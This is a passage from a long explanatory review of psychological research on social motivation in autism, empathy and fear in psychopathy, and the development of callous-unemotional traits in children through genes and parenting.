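The contrast with Williams syndrome is the best reason to think that autism involves a change in the desire for company. In a study that Asada and Itakura describe, parents rated people with Williams syndrome as the most sociable and autistic people as the least, with typical people and those with Down syndrome in between. The Down syndrome group helps to rule out intellectual disability as the cause. Learning experiments also support the contrast, since social feedback improved learning in Williams syndrome, whereas autistic people learned worse from social rewards than from money. But the two experiments used different tasks, and parents' ratings reflect what a child does rather than what the child wants. One autistic participant's parent reported that he avoided people whenever possible, which could be due to either indifference or overload.

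If attachment and romantic interest are intact in people who care little for casual company, then the human desire for company consists of several drives. That would be a more surprising discovery than a single drive being weak. But the evidence still comes mostly from comparing group averages, which can't show whether the autistic people who love their parents in the usual way are the same people who have little interest in friends.

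Clinicians also diagnose autism partly from reduced interest in other people, which creates the same circularity as selecting people for callousness. To find out whether a drive for company can be weak on its own, researchers would do better to select people by measured social motivation, whether or not they are autistic, and see what else differs.

The variation among autistic people is more informative than the average. According to the theory, those who want company most should have had the most practice and become the most skilled. Jaswal and Akhtar cite a 2016 study by Garman and colleagues that found the opposite: autistic young people with higher social motivation were worse at recognising emotions in faces. *Social Cognition, Social Skill, and Social Motivation Minimally Predict Social Interaction Outcomes* found that both motivation and skill were weak predictors of how well a conversation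 would go. These findings do not rule out an effect of motivation in infancy, but they agree with the evidence from Williams syndrome that wanting company is separate from being socially skilled.

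## Being moved by another's distress: psychopathy

Many people with psychopathy are sociable, and some are charming, but they seem to lack the discomfort that most people feel when someone nearby is frightened or in pain. Psychologists disagree about why. People with psychopathy may not find others' distress unpleasant, may feel little fear of any kind, or may be paying attention to something else.

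### What Hare's checklist measures

Most of the evidence depends on Hare's checklist. Raters score each of its 20 items 0 for no evidence of a trait, 1 for some evidence or 2 for pervasive evidence. Eight items make up Factor 1, which covers interpersonal and emotional traits such as deceitfulness and lack of remorse. Ten make up Factor 2, which covers an impulsive, irresponsible way of life and antisocial behaviour. The other two, about casual sex and short marriages, belong to neither factor.

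In *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, Radecki, Maurer and colleagues (2026) used the usual cutoffs, counting scores of 30 or more as high psychopathy and 20 or less as low. Of their 804 American prisoners, 178 scored high, 289 scored low and 337 fell in between.

Two people with the same total can have quite different traits. Someone with full marks on everything outside Factor 1 has 24 points, and needs only 6 of the 16 points on Factor 1 to reach 30. Among Radecki's prisoners, the lowest Factor 1 score in the psychopathic group was 8, and the highest in the non-psychopathic group was 12. So at least one man in the non-psychopathic group had more of the interpersonal and emotional traits than some of the men with psychopathy.

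This matters because the factors are related to different kinds of empathy. When Radecki and colleagues separated them, men with higher Factor 1 scores reported less concern for others, while those with higher Factor 2 scores reported taking other people's perspective less often. Campos and colleagues similarly found that groups selected for antisocial behaviour, rather than for psychopathy, were 0.43 of a standard deviation below average on cognitive empathy but only 0.11 below on affective empathy. A sample of criminals may therefore be bad at reading people for reasons that have little to do with callousness.

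Researchers study prisoners because prisons have enough people with high psychopathy scores. Sonne and Gash (2018), in *Psychopathy to Altruism*, cite estimates that 16% of male prisoners in the United States have psychopathy, compared with about 8% of men and 2% of women in prisons in England and Wales. But prisoners differ from other people in many ways besides callousness. About 90% of Radecki's participants reported a violent crime, and those with high psychopathy had used drugs for somewhat longer than those with low psychopathy. Drug use and head injuries can change how a brain reacts to emotion. *A Bayesian Account of Psychopathy* adds that some researchers compare psychopathic prisoners with healthy volunteers, while others compare them with less psychopathic prisoners, and that they don't always match the groups for IQ.

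### Distress as a brake on violence

In the 1990s, the British psychologist James Blair proposed that humans have an innate "violence inhibition mechanism". Biologists had observed that many animals stop attacking when a beaten rival makes a submissive gesture, such as exposing its throat. Blair thought that a sad or frightened face, or the sound of crying, might have a similar effect on people. His theory describes how such a reaction could develop into a conscience:

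1. A small boy hits his sister, and she cries.
2. Her crying makes him pause and produces a burst of bodily arousal. This reaction is innate, and he does not have to work out what she is thinking.
3. The arousal feels unpleasant. After several such episodes, he associates the feeling with hitting.
4. Eventually, just thinking about hitting her brings back some of the feeling, and he holds back before she has a chance to cry.
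5. He comes to regard hitting as bad in itself. He doesn't feel this way about talking in class, because nobody cries when he does it.

A boy without the reaction in step 2 could still learn that adults forbid hitting, but the ban would seem to him like any other rule, one to obey only when someone is watching. As with hunger, a small part of the result is innate and the rest is learned.

The main early evidence was physiological. In 1997, Blair and colleagues measured how much 18 men with psychopathy and 18 other inmates sweated while looking at pictures. *No feelings for me, no feelings for you* (Burghart and Mier, 2022) reports that the men with psychopathy reacted less than the others to pictures of people in distress, but did not differ in their reactions to threatening or neutral pictures. The theory predicts this, since a missing brake on violence should not affect the reaction to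 a gun. But with so few participants, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference in reactions to threat.

A brake on violence also doesn't explain many other features of psychopathy, such as impulsiveness and trouble learning from punishment. And stopping an attack isn't the same as compassion, since a man could freeze at the sound of crying and then walk away.

### Distress as a lesson

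Blair later gave learning a larger role. In this version of the theory, another person's distress is a kind of punishment, and the amygdala links it with whatever caused it. The amygdala passes this information to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which represents how bad the result of an action would be as the person decides what to do. If the amygdala forms only weak links, hurting someone doesn't look like a bad option. The same weakness would also explain why ordinary punishment is less effective in psychopathy, which the original theory could not.

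In *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) describe another part of the theory. People with psychopathy have trouble with response reversal, which means changing a habit when it stops working. Someone who keeps repeating the habit will often be frustrated, and frustration can lead to aggression. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex have similar trouble, but they rarely have all the traits of psychopathy, so damage there alone is probably not enough to cause psychopathy.

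If psychopathy interferes with learning from distress, it should affect judgements about frightening someone more than judgements about physically injuring them, because an injury can be described without anyone looking upset. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* tested this in people outside prison. Those with more psychopathic traits judged causing fear differently, but their judgements about physical harm were close to normal. This fits Blair's account and may explain why studies using standard moral dilemmas, which are mostly about killing or injuring people, have often found nothing unusual.

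S.M.'s apparent concern for others doesn't refute the theory, since she may have learned to care before she lost her amygdalae. Someone who lost both amygdalae in infancy and still grew up kind would be stronger evidence against it.

### Too little fear

The American psychologist David Lykken had a simpler explanation, that people with psychopathy feel little fear. In an experiment published in 1957, he asked participants to learn a sequence of 20 choices among four levers. At each step one lever was correct, and one of the three wrong levers gave an electric shock. Offenders with the classic traits of psychopathy learned the sequence as well as other people did, but they did less to avoid the shocks, which suggests that the prospect of a shock did not affect them much.

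Lykken thought this explained how such people grow up without much conscience. Parents mostly teach children to behave by disapproving of them or punishing them, and this works badly on a child who isn't worried about either.

There is a lot of evidence that people with psychopathy react weakly to threat. *Electrodermal reactivity in an aversive countdown task* (2025) notes that they sweat less than others in response to threatening or unpleasant things, though most of the research has involved offenders. This pattern may not apply equally to women. *Psychopathic female criminals exhibit unexpected patterns of emotional processing* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which women prisoners with psychopathic traits did not show the expected fearlessness when they looked at unpleasant pictures. They seemed instead to be defending themselves against the emotion, and felt less in control.

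Low fear doesn't explain callousness well, though, as S.M.'s case suggests. Many mountaineers and firefighters also seem to combine low fear with concern for others. Perhaps fearlessness makes a child harder to teach, so that callousness develops only if the child also reacts weakly to distress or has an unsuitable upbringing.

### Attention to something else

Joseph Newman, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed that people with psychopathy can react normally to threats and to other people's feelings, but don't notice them when pursuing a goal. A robber focused on the money would overlook the teller's terror, much as a driver looking for a street sign might not hear the radio.

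In 2010, Newman's team tested this with 125 prisoners. The prisoners watched coloured letters on a screen, knowing that a shock might follow letters of one colour. Occasional bursts of noise made them blink, and the researchers measured how much harder they blinked when a shock was possible, which is a standard measure of fear. When the task was to report the colour of the letters, prisoners with psychopathy showed as much fear on this measure as the others. They showed less than the others when the task was to report something else about the letters and colour was irrelevant. A general lack of fear can't explain this, because the threat of a shock was the same in both tasks.

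Burghart and Mier describe a newer version of the idea as an attentional bottleneck. In this version, people with psychopathy can process only a little at a time and miss whatever is irrelevant to their goal, including a victim's feelings.

It is hard to tell whether narrow attention causes indifference to other people's distress or results from it. Most people find a scream hard to ignore because it matters to them. If someone else's pain didn't matter to you, it wouldn't interrupt you, and your attention would appear narrow. The startle experiment avoids this problem because the shock was a threat to the prisoners themselves, and they presumably cared about that. But it shows only that attention affects their fear, and attention may not affect their concern for others in the same way.

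*Unzipping empathy in psychopathy* combines several of these theories. In its "zipper" model, the emotional and cognitive parts of empathy normally join like the two sides of a zipper, but people with psychopathy leave them mostly apart while they pursue their own aims. The model assigns different roles to the basolateral and central parts of the amygdala. Combining the theories makes the evidence easier to explain but the resulting model harder to refute.

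### Empathy on request

If attention is the main problem, telling people with psychopathy to attend to someone's feelings should restore a normal reaction. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes how Harma Meffert and colleagues tried this in 2013 with 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 comparison participants. The participants lay in a scanner and watched films of hands, some showing one person hurting another. They were then told to feel what the person in the film was feeling, and watched again. Finally, an experimenter did the same things to the participants' own hands to identify which parts of the brain were active when they felt pain themselves.

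When they just watched the film, the offenders showed less activity in these parts of the brain than the comparison group did. Most of the difference disappeared when they tried to feel what the person in the film felt. The offenders could apparently do something like empathising but did not do it spontaneously. That interpretation is a little speculative, because activity in the same regions doesn't prove that they felt anything for the person.

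Burghart and Mier mention a similar experiment by Arbuckle and Shane (2017), who asked 22 people on parole to increase their concern for people in pain. Activity rose in brain areas associated with affective empathy, including among participants with high checklist scores. Tests of understanding have had similar results. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that people with psychopathic traits do as well as others when asked to take someone's perspective, but considerably worse when doing so would help but nobody has asked them to.

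Jean Decety's group at the University of Chicago got a less encouraging result. According to Scientific American's *Psychopaths Might Have an Impaired Empathy Circuit*, the researchers scanned 121 male prisoners as they looked at photographs of painful moments, such as a foot stepping on a nail. The men had to imagine the accident happening either to themselves or to someone else. *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking* (2013) reports that when they imagined someone else in pain, those with higher Factor 1 scores had weaker responses in the amygdala and insula, so the instruction had not restored a normal response.

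The two experiments gave slightly different instructions. Meffert's participants had to try to share the pain, whereas a man can picture someone with a nail in their foot without trying to share it. Films of a hand may also affect people more than photographs do. Instructions seem to help, but they may not make the response fully normal in the most callous people.

Decety's group also found that among the men with high psychopathy, Factor 1 scores predicted activity in the ventral striatum when they imagined others in pain. This region responds to rewards, but also to many things that people don't enjoy, so the finding doesn't show that the men enjoyed the thought. Indifference to suffering is much better established in psychopathy than pleasure in it. The University of Chicago's headline about related work with 80 prisoners, *Psychopaths are not neurally equipped to have concern for others*,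 is also too strong, because people whose brains can respond to another's pain on instruction must have at least some of the equipment.

### Knowing that something is wrong

Blair's theory predicts that people with psychopathy won't distinguish between harming someone and just breaking a rule. *Psychopaths and blame* explains the usual test for this distinction, which psychologists first used with children. From about age three, children say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting would still be wrong. Psychologists call hitting a moral transgression and talking in class a conventional one.

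In 1995, Blair gave the test to 20 men, half with high checklist scores. All were in secure psychiatric hospitals and, as *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* notes, belonged to the legal category of "Psychopathic Disorder". The men with high scores did not reliably distinguish the two kinds of transgression. They were also less likely to mention the victim's suffering when explaining why an act was wrong.

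Blair had predicted that the psychopaths would treat hitting like talking in class, as something acceptable with permission. Instead, they made the opposite mistake and said that nearly everything would be wrong whatever anyone in authority thought. Blair suggested that they wanted to convince the staff they had reformed, which is plausible for men who hoped to be released. If so, the test may have measured how they wanted to appear.

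Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed this incentive in 2012. They told 109 prisoners that other people had judged half of the acts on a list to be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked the prisoners to pick out that half, so they could no longer call everything wrong. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, but IQ and scores on some parts of the checklist did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that people with psychopathy can't tell what is morally wrong.

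This test was larger and better designed, but it asked what *other people* consider wrong. Someone could answer correctly without agreeing, just as an atheist can list the seven deadly sins. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online experiment that asked some participants whether they personally found an action acceptable and others whether society would. People with psychopathic traits differed in their own standards and, somewhat, in what they thought society accepts, and both differences seemed to contribute to the link between psychopathy and unusual moral judgements.

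Most people with psychopathy can probably tell which acts others regard as seriously wrong, and the evidence that they can't is weak. It is harder to test whether they see harm as wrong in the way other people do, because a clever person can give the right answer without feeling that harm is wrong.

### Questionnaires and unfamiliar feelings

Burghart and Mier combined 72 articles, covering 15,016 adults who had filled in a standard questionnaire about empathy, one about understanding their own feelings, or both. Psychopathy had a correlation of −0.29 with concern for others, −0.22 with taking other people's perspective, and −0.14 with feeling distressed at the sight of someone suffering. These links are fairly weak. A correlation of −0.29 means psychopathy accounts for about 8% of the differences in concern.

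Even that link may come partly from asking similar questions twice. Concern correlated most strongly with "meanness" (−0.62) and "coldheartedness" (−0.51), two scales from psychopathy questionnaires that also measure a lack of feeling for others. With Hare's checklist, which a trained rater scores, the correlation between Factor 1 and concern was only −0.02. That figure came from six samples and its plausible range was −0.29 to 0.26, so it doesn't rule out a moderate link, and Radecki did find one in a much larger sample.

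Prisoners may not describe themselves accurately, either. Burghart, Sahm and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy*, gave questionnaires to 315 people from the community and 50 patients in a German forensic hospital. The patients reported many more psychopathic traits but no less empathy. They may have been as empathic as the community group, but patients' answers to one question about concern did little to predict their answers to another, so this measure was very unreliable for them.

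Performance tests avoid some of these problems. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, by Song, Jones and colleagues, pooled 42 studies in which 7,463 people had to work out what others were thinking or feeling. Those with more psychopathic traits did worse, so the weakness in cognitive empathy appears in test performance as well as in people's descriptions of themselves.

Some people may fail to share others' feelings because they have trouble recognising their own, which psychologists call alexithymia. Someone with alexithymia might notice a tight chest and a racing heart without realising they are afraid, and might then find it hard to recognise fear in a friend. Burghart and Mier found a correlation of 0.21 between alexithymia and psychopathy. In the 2024 study, alexithymia statistically accounted for part of the link between psychopathy and low empathy. But the participants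 answered the questions at about the same time, so the results can't show that alexithymia came first.

Alexithymia is unlikely to be the main cause of callousness, because it is strongest in the wrong people. One questionnaire that Burghart and Mier examined distinguishes primary psychopathy, which is callous and low in anxiety, from secondary psychopathy, which is impulsive and anxious. The correlations were as follows:

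| | Primary psychopathy | Secondary psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | −0.49 | −0.23 |
| Alexithymia | 0.28 | 0.43 |

*Alexithymia as a Transdiagnostic Precursor to Empathy Abnormalities* also associates alexithymia more with secondary than with primary psychopathy. If alexithymia caused most of the lack of concern, people with secondary traits should show less concern than people with primary traits. Alexithymia may explain why some impulsive, troubled offenders seem unfeeling, but the lack of concern in the coldest people needs another explanation.

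### What brain scans have found

Early brain scans seemed to confirm the predictions of Blair's later theory. Researchers reported weak amygdala responses and smaller amygdalae in people with psychopathy, and the theory entered textbooks and courtrooms. Larger reviews have since made the evidence look much weaker.

In 2022, Philip Deming, Mickela Heilicher and Michael Koenigs reviewed MRI studies of the amygdala in psychopathy and found that most had detected no relationship. An earlier analysis by Deming and Koenigs, *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy*, had found more amygdala activity in people with psychopathy, but it included only studies that analysed the whole brain. In 2024, Deming and colleagues reviewed 101 studies of the medial frontal cortex, which includes the ventromedial area in Blair's theory. Of the 1,573 tests in those studies, 85.4% gave no significant result,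 and the significant results were widely scattered.

Small studies can miss a real effect. If psychopathy reduced a brain response by 0.4 of a standard deviation, a study comparing 20 people with psychopathy to 20 without would have only about a one in four chance of finding a significant difference. Larger studies should then find one much more often, but in the 2024 review they did so only marginally more often. A consistent effect of any size in these regions therefore seems unlikely.

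Readers of the field's review articles would have had little idea of this. In Nautilus' *What We Still Get Wrong About Psychopaths*, the philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen describes a comparison of 38 brain-structure studies with 45 reviews published over the same period. In the studies, 64% of results were null. The reviews reported an average of 9% null results, and 19 mentioned none. For the amygdala, the reviews reported under 3% null results, compared with about 70% in the studies. Larsen suspects that scientists have been making their findings look better than they are, though he accepts that some may have overlooked null results by mistake.

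Larsen concludes that no reliable evidence links psychopathy to any kind of brain abnormality. He and several of the other critics often work together, so their reviews are not entirely independent. Larsen's conclusion also seems to conflict with Radecki's results. In Radecki's sample, men with high psychopathy had a larger cortical surface in 65 of 360 regions. A statistical model built on some of the men explained about 8% of the differences in Factor 1 scores among the rest. With 804 participants, chance is a less likely explanation than it was in older studies. However, earlier researchers had mostly reported less brain tissue in psychopathy, and none of the brain measurements was related to the men's answers about empathy.

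Even a reliably weak amygdala response would be hard to interpret. Marsh discusses three analyses of healthy people that did not find the amygdala to be more active in fear than in other emotions. Other researchers have disputed this, but it would be risky to use amygdala activity as a measure of how much someone else's fear affects a person.

These problems undermine Blair's claims about the brain more than his claims about learning. A person could react weakly to distress without any brain difference that MRI can detect, especially if the important circuits are small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus or brainstem, as Byrnes supposes.

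### Boys who don't care and boys who misread

Autistic people can also seem unmoved by other people's feelings. In 2010, Alice Jones, Francesca Happé, Essi Viding and colleagues tested whether the reason is the same as in psychopathy. They compared 96 boys aged 9 to 16 in four groups: boys with psychopathic tendencies, autistic boys, boys with behaviour problems but no psychopathic tendencies, and boys with none of these.

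The boys with psychopathic tendencies were as good as the comparison boys at working out what other people were thinking, but they reported feeling less fear and caring less about the victims of aggression. The autistic boys had trouble working out what people were thinking, but cared about victims as much as the comparison boys did. Boys who behaved badly but did not have psychopathic tendencies were not unusual in either respect.

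This is close to a double dissociation, and it supports the idea that knowing what someone feels is separate from caring about it. It is stronger evidence than most comparisons of adults because the same researchers gave all the groups the same tests. The results from the boys with only behaviour problems also help rule out the possibility that bad behaviour, or the trouble it causes, is enough to make a boy uncaring.

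The study has two limitations. The researchers measured caring by asking the boys how they would feel, and a boy with psychopathic tendencies may be more willing than others to admit that he wouldn't mind. The groups were also small, with about two dozen boys in each, so the test of perspective-taking could have missed a modest weakness in the psychopathic group. The pooled results from adults suggest that psychopathy does involve such a weakness.

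Alexithymia, which is trouble identifying feelings, including one's own, complicates the contrast with autism because many autistic people have it and many do not. In 2010, Geoffrey Bird and colleagues found that weak responses in the insula to another person's pain were related to alexithymia and not to autism. An autistic person who seems not to share a friend's sadness may therefore have alexithymia, which is quite different from recognising the sadness and not minding it.

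### People who give a kidney to a stranger

If people vary in how strongly others' distress affects them, some should be unusually sensitive to it. In 2014, Abigail Marsh and colleagues looked for such people among those who had donated a kidney to a stranger. These donors undergo major surgery for someone they have usually never met, so they are unlikely to be acting from ordinary motives such as family loyalty or hope of a returned favour.

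The researchers scanned 19 donors and 20 other people. The donors had larger right amygdalae on average, and these responded more strongly to frightened faces. The donors were also better at recognising fear, particularly those whose amygdalae responded most strongly. Marsh and colleagues pointed out that studies of psychopathy had found the reverse.

Sonne and Gash go further and put everyone on a single spectrum from selfish to selfless, with callous psychopaths at one end and extreme altruists at the other. They suggest that most people are in the middle, and that culture can shift a whole population in either direction. The curve they draw is hypothetical and isn't plotted from measurements.

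The comparison with psychopathy has some problems. The weak amygdala response in psychopathy has turned out to be an unreliable finding, and the evidence on donors comes from only 19 people. More fundamentally, a donor does not see the face of the person who needs the kidney, so a quick reaction to frightened faces can't directly cause the decision to donate. The donor might have learned from such reactions, over many years, to take other people's suffering seriously, much as Blair's theory describes. But most people who are good at noticing fear don't donate a kidney, so donation must require something else, such as a conviction that strangers matter as much as friends.

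### A missing drive, a weak one or an overlooked signal

Suppose that taking a toy is worth 3 points of pleasure to a child and that the tears of the child who loses it normally cost 10. The total is −7, and most children learn not to do it. Psychopathic traits could change this sum in three ways:

- **The drive is missing.** The tears cost nothing, and taking the toy is worth 3.
- **The drive is weak.** The tears cost 2, and taking the toy is worth 1.
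- **The child rarely notices.** The tears cost 10, but the child registers them only one time in five. The average cost is 2, and taking the toy is again worth 1 on average.

A child with a weak drive and a child with poor attention would learn to take toys equally often, so a parent could not tell them apart by that behavior alone. If an adult makes them look at the crying child, the inattentive child should feel the full −10, while the child with a weak drive should still feel only −2. A child without the drive should feel nothing, whether or not an adult makes them look.

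The idea that the drive is completely missing is the hardest to reconcile with the evidence. Meffert's offenders responded when asked to, as did Arbuckle and Shane's parolees, and most studies find differences of degree. But the drive could still be missing in a few extreme cases that don't show up in group averages. Some of the offenders may also have been using imagination and memory to produce a response that most people have automatically.

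Attention explains Meffert's results well and is the best explanation of the startle experiment. It is less convincing for Decety's experiment, because the most callous men responded weakly even when their task was to think about someone else's pain. It also doesn't explain why the bank robber Hare interviewed noticed the teller's distress but was only puzzled by it.

A weak response to distress, made weaker by narrow attention, best fits the evidence. The two would reinforce each other, since a child who barely responds to distress can easily overlook it, and so learns less from it. Their relative importance probably varies from person to person. Factor 1 seems more closely related to weak concern, while impulsiveness, alexithymia and life in prison could each make someone look callous for other reasons. How the response becomes weak in childhood and whether someone who learned to care can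 later lose the capacity are separate questions.

The most useful experiment would measure bodily reactions to real distress with and without instructions to empathise, in people chosen for high Factor 1 scores whether or not they had ever been in prison. It should also test whether practice has any lasting effect. Nobody gives such instructions outside a laboratory, so an ability to empathise on request will protect other people only if participants start to use it unprompted.

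## How callousness develops in children

Researchers look for the origins of psychopathy in children with callous-unemotional (CU) traits. Genes account for much of the variation in these traits among children. But the traits often change as children get older, and how parents treat them seems to matter too.

### Ratings and how they change

The most common measure of callousness in children is the Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits, a list of 24 statements such as "Does not show his/her emotions to others". A parent, a teacher or the young person rates how true each one is. Large studies often use shorter lists. The Twins Early Development Study, which follows twins born in England and Wales in the mid-1990s, used seven items, including whether the child is kind to younger children and feels guilty after doing something wrong.

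Clinicians don't diagnose callous-unemotional (CU) traits on their own, but they can add the phrase "with limited prosocial emotions" to a diagnosis of conduct disorder, which covers persistent aggression and serious rule-breaking. *Maternal psychopathic traits prospectively predict youth callous-unemotional traits* (Thomson and James, 2026) cites an estimate that about 19% of young people with conduct disorder meet the criteria for the added phrase.

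Ratings of very young children need particular care. *Measurement invariance of the inventory of Callous‑Unemotional traits in different age groups* warns that preschoolers may show no remorse simply because they are still learning to understand and manage emotions. Their scores also change a good deal. In *Clinical Characteristics of Preschool Children with Oppositional Defiant Disorder and Callous-Unemotional Traits*, ratings at ages three and five correlated at 0.40, and at only 0.03 for the items about showing little emotion.

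Older children's scores are not much steadier. Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, analysed mothers' ratings of 8,958 pairs of twins at ages 7, 9, 12 and 16. The ratings at 7 and 16 correlated at 0.31, so the earlier rating predicted only about 10% of the differences between children nine years later. Measurement error explains some of this instability, but other studies have also found a lot of change. *The Role of Callous-Unemotional Traits on Adolescent Positive and Negative Emotional Reactivity* gives a range of 0.27 to 0.84 for correlations between earlier and later scores.

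The twins' average score fell from 3.07 out of 14 at age 7 to 2.33 at age 12, then rose to 2.61 at 16. Takahashi and colleagues estimated that scores fell by an average of 0.66 points per decade, with a standard deviation of about 1.13 in the rate of change between children. If these rates follow a bell curve, the traits declined in roughly 72% of children and increased in 28%.

Most of those children were never very callous. *Stability Subtypes of Callous–Unemotional Traits and Conduct Disorder Symptoms* describes a study that followed children from age 7 to 12. Among those with persistent conduct problems, callous-unemotional traits stayed the same in some children, rose in others and fell in others. A study of preschoolers also found one or more groups whose traits rose and one or more whose traits fell.

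High scores in childhood are a poor guide to adult psychopathy. *Possible Interventions for Preventing the Development of Psychopathic Traits* describes a study that followed participants from age 13 to 24. Of the fifth whose mothers had rated them most psychopathic at 13, only half met the criteria for psychopathy at 24. That is still at least a tenth of the whole sample, a far higher rate than in the general population, so the sample or the threshold must have been unusual. Low scores were more informative, because very few low scorers met the criteria as adults.

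### What twins show about inheritance

As with eye-looking, doubling the gap between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins gives a rough estimate of heritability. Doubling is necessary because fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people, so the gap reflects only half of the genetic effect.

The same correlations also give estimates of the influence of environment. Any likeness between identical twins that heritability doesn't explain comes from their shared environment, such as the family's income. Differences between them come from individual environment, such as having different friends, or from measurement error.

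*The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits* (Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations for two samples. One had 1,196 American twins aged 6 to 11, all from neighbourhoods with above-average poverty. The other had 13,486 seven-year-olds from the Twins Early Development Study.

| | American twins | British twins |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, identical twins | 0.46 | 0.65 |
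| Correlation, fraternal twins | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Heritability (twice the gap) | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Shared environment (identical correlation minus heritability) | −0.06 | 0.09 |
| Individual environment and error (1 minus identical correlation) | 0.54 | 0.35 |

A share can't be negative, so the −0.06 amounts to zero. The researchers' full statistical models gave similar heritabilities, of 51% and 59%.

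Earlier heritability estimates for middle childhood and adolescence range from 36% to 67%. The top figure matches a well-known 2005 study by Essi Viding and colleagues of seven-year-olds with extremely high CU scores. They measured how far the scores of these children's twins fell back towards the average. If genes matter, an identical twin's score should stay closer to the extreme than a fraternal twin's. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* gives the resulting heritability as 67%. According to *Born this way?*, the team also found no sign that shared environment mattered in children who had both CU traits and antisocial behaviour.

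Differences in measurement probably explain part of the range. The seven items in the British study don't correlate very well, and random error makes twins look less alike, which lowers heritability estimates. The same mother usually rates both twins, which could raise the estimates if she thinks identical twins are more similar than they are. Viding's team avoided this problem by using teachers' ratings.

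Genes also influence how callous traits change as children grow. Takahashi and colleagues estimated heritability at 76.5% for the level of these traits at age seven and 43.6% for the rate at which they changed afterwards, with mostly different genes influencing each. Some genes may begin to have an effect only at puberty, or only when a child enters a new environment.

### Two routes to similar behaviour

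Some children with callous-unemotional (CU) traits are calm and others are very anxious. Psychologists call these the primary and secondary variants. In the usual theory, primary CU traits come mainly from genes, while secondary traits are a reaction to abuse or other adversity. An anxious boy might learn to shut out feelings he can't bear, and end up looking much like a boy who never felt them strongly.

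If the theory is right, CU traits should be less heritable in anxious children. Humayun, Kahn and colleagues (2014) tested this in part of the British twin sample in *Callous-Unemotional Traits and Anxiety in a Community Sample of 7-Year-Olds*. They estimated heritability at 75% in 627 children with high CU traits and low anxiety, and at 66% in 119 with high CU traits and high anxiety. The difference was in the predicted direction but not statistically significant, and the anxious group was small.

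Tomlinson and colleagues used a more powerful method that included children at every level of anxiety. In both samples, individual environment had more influence on CU traits in more anxious children. The evidence that genetic influence also varied with anxiety was weaker, and depended on whether the model let the influence of shared environment vary too. The table shows what the published coefficients imply for the British twins.

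| Share of differences in CU traits | Lowest anxiety score | Halfway up the scale |
|---|---|---|
| **Without shared environment** | | |
| Genes | 87% | 49% |
| Individual environment | 13% | 51% |
| **With shared environment** | | |
| Genes | 29% | 60% |
| Shared environment | 58% | 1% |
| Individual environment | 13% | 39% |

In both versions, individual environment matters more as anxiety rises, but genes matter less in one and more in the other. The version with shared environment fitted the data better, but it is hard to believe because it makes shared environment the main influence on the calmest children when its overall share is only about 7%. Tomlinson and colleagues suspect that the estimates become unstable when an influence is that small. Their results support the idea that experience matters more in anxious children, but leave it uncertain whether genes matter less.

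Abuse is linked to the primary variant as well as the secondary one. *Maltreatment and parenting in youth with primary and secondary callous‐unemotional traits* (Todorov, Kohls and colleagues, 2024) compared 885 young people with conduct disorder to 946 typical ones. Young people with either variant had experienced more abuse, neglect and poor parenting than the typical group, and the two variants did not differ in this respect. So a doctor can't assume that a calm, callous child has had a good home. Perhaps the same mistreatment affects anxious children more. This would fit an earlier meta-analysis by Todorov's team, in which maltreatment correlated with CU traits at 0.23 overall and more strongly where anxiety was high.

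### Separating parenting from shared genes

Harsh parents tend to have more callous children, and warm parents less callous ones. Hyde, Trentacosta and Bezek (2025), in *Annual Research Review*, explain how this could happen even if parenting had no effect on callousness. Parents and children share genes, and the same genes might make the parent harsh and the child callous. A child's genes can also lead to behaviour that provokes harsh treatment. In a meta-analysis the review cites, children's genes accounted for over 40% of the differences in how harshly parents treated them.

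In *Associations between parental psychopathic traits, parenting, and adolescent callous-unemotional traits*, Dotterer, Burt and colleagues (2021) studied 550 adolescent twins. Parents with more of the interpersonal and emotional traits of psychopathy were harsher and less warm, and their children were more callous. Genes, parenting or both could explain the children's callousness, and the two are hard to separate in ordinary families.

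Adoption studies can help separate the effects of inheritance from those of parenting. The Early Growth and Development Study follows 561 children who were adopted, on average, a few days after birth. In 2016, Luke Hyde and colleagues reported that children whose birth mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour were more callous at 27 months. The researchers had watched the adoptive parents get the children to tidy up toys at 18 months. When the adoptive parents used a lot of praise and other positive reinforcement, the birth mother's history no longer made much difference.

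*Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents* describes a related analysis of the same families, led by Rebecca Waller. Fearless birth mothers tended to have fearless toddlers, who were later more callous. Very positive parenting by the adoptive mother weakened this link. Birth mothers with little interest in closeness also tended to have more callous children.

These are some of the best studies of parenting and callousness, but they have limitations. A birth mother provides the womb as well as genes, so drinking or stress in pregnancy could explain part of her influence. The children were also only 27 months old, and ratings at that age predict little about what a child will be like later.

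Comparing identical twins provides a different test, because genes can't explain why they differ. Waller and colleagues found that the twin whose parents were harsher tended to be more aggressive and more callous, while the twin who received less warmth tended to be more callous but not more aggressive. Parents might still have become colder towards a twin who was already difficult for some other reason. In a later analysis by Tomlinson and others, genes explained almost all of the link between harshness and CU traits, but only about half of the link with warmth. The evidence for an independent effect is therefore stronger for warmth than for harshness.

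In *Using machine learning to identify parenting features prospectively related to callous-unemotional traits*, Paz, Vogel and colleagues (2026) asked which aspects of parenting best predict callousness years later. They used 74 measures of parenting, taken when the children were between 6 months and 7½ years old, mostly from films of parents and children playing or from home visits. They trained a program, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on data from three quarters of the 792 children and tested it on the rest. Its predictions accounted for 8.2% of the variation in callous-unemotional traits at age 12 to 14.

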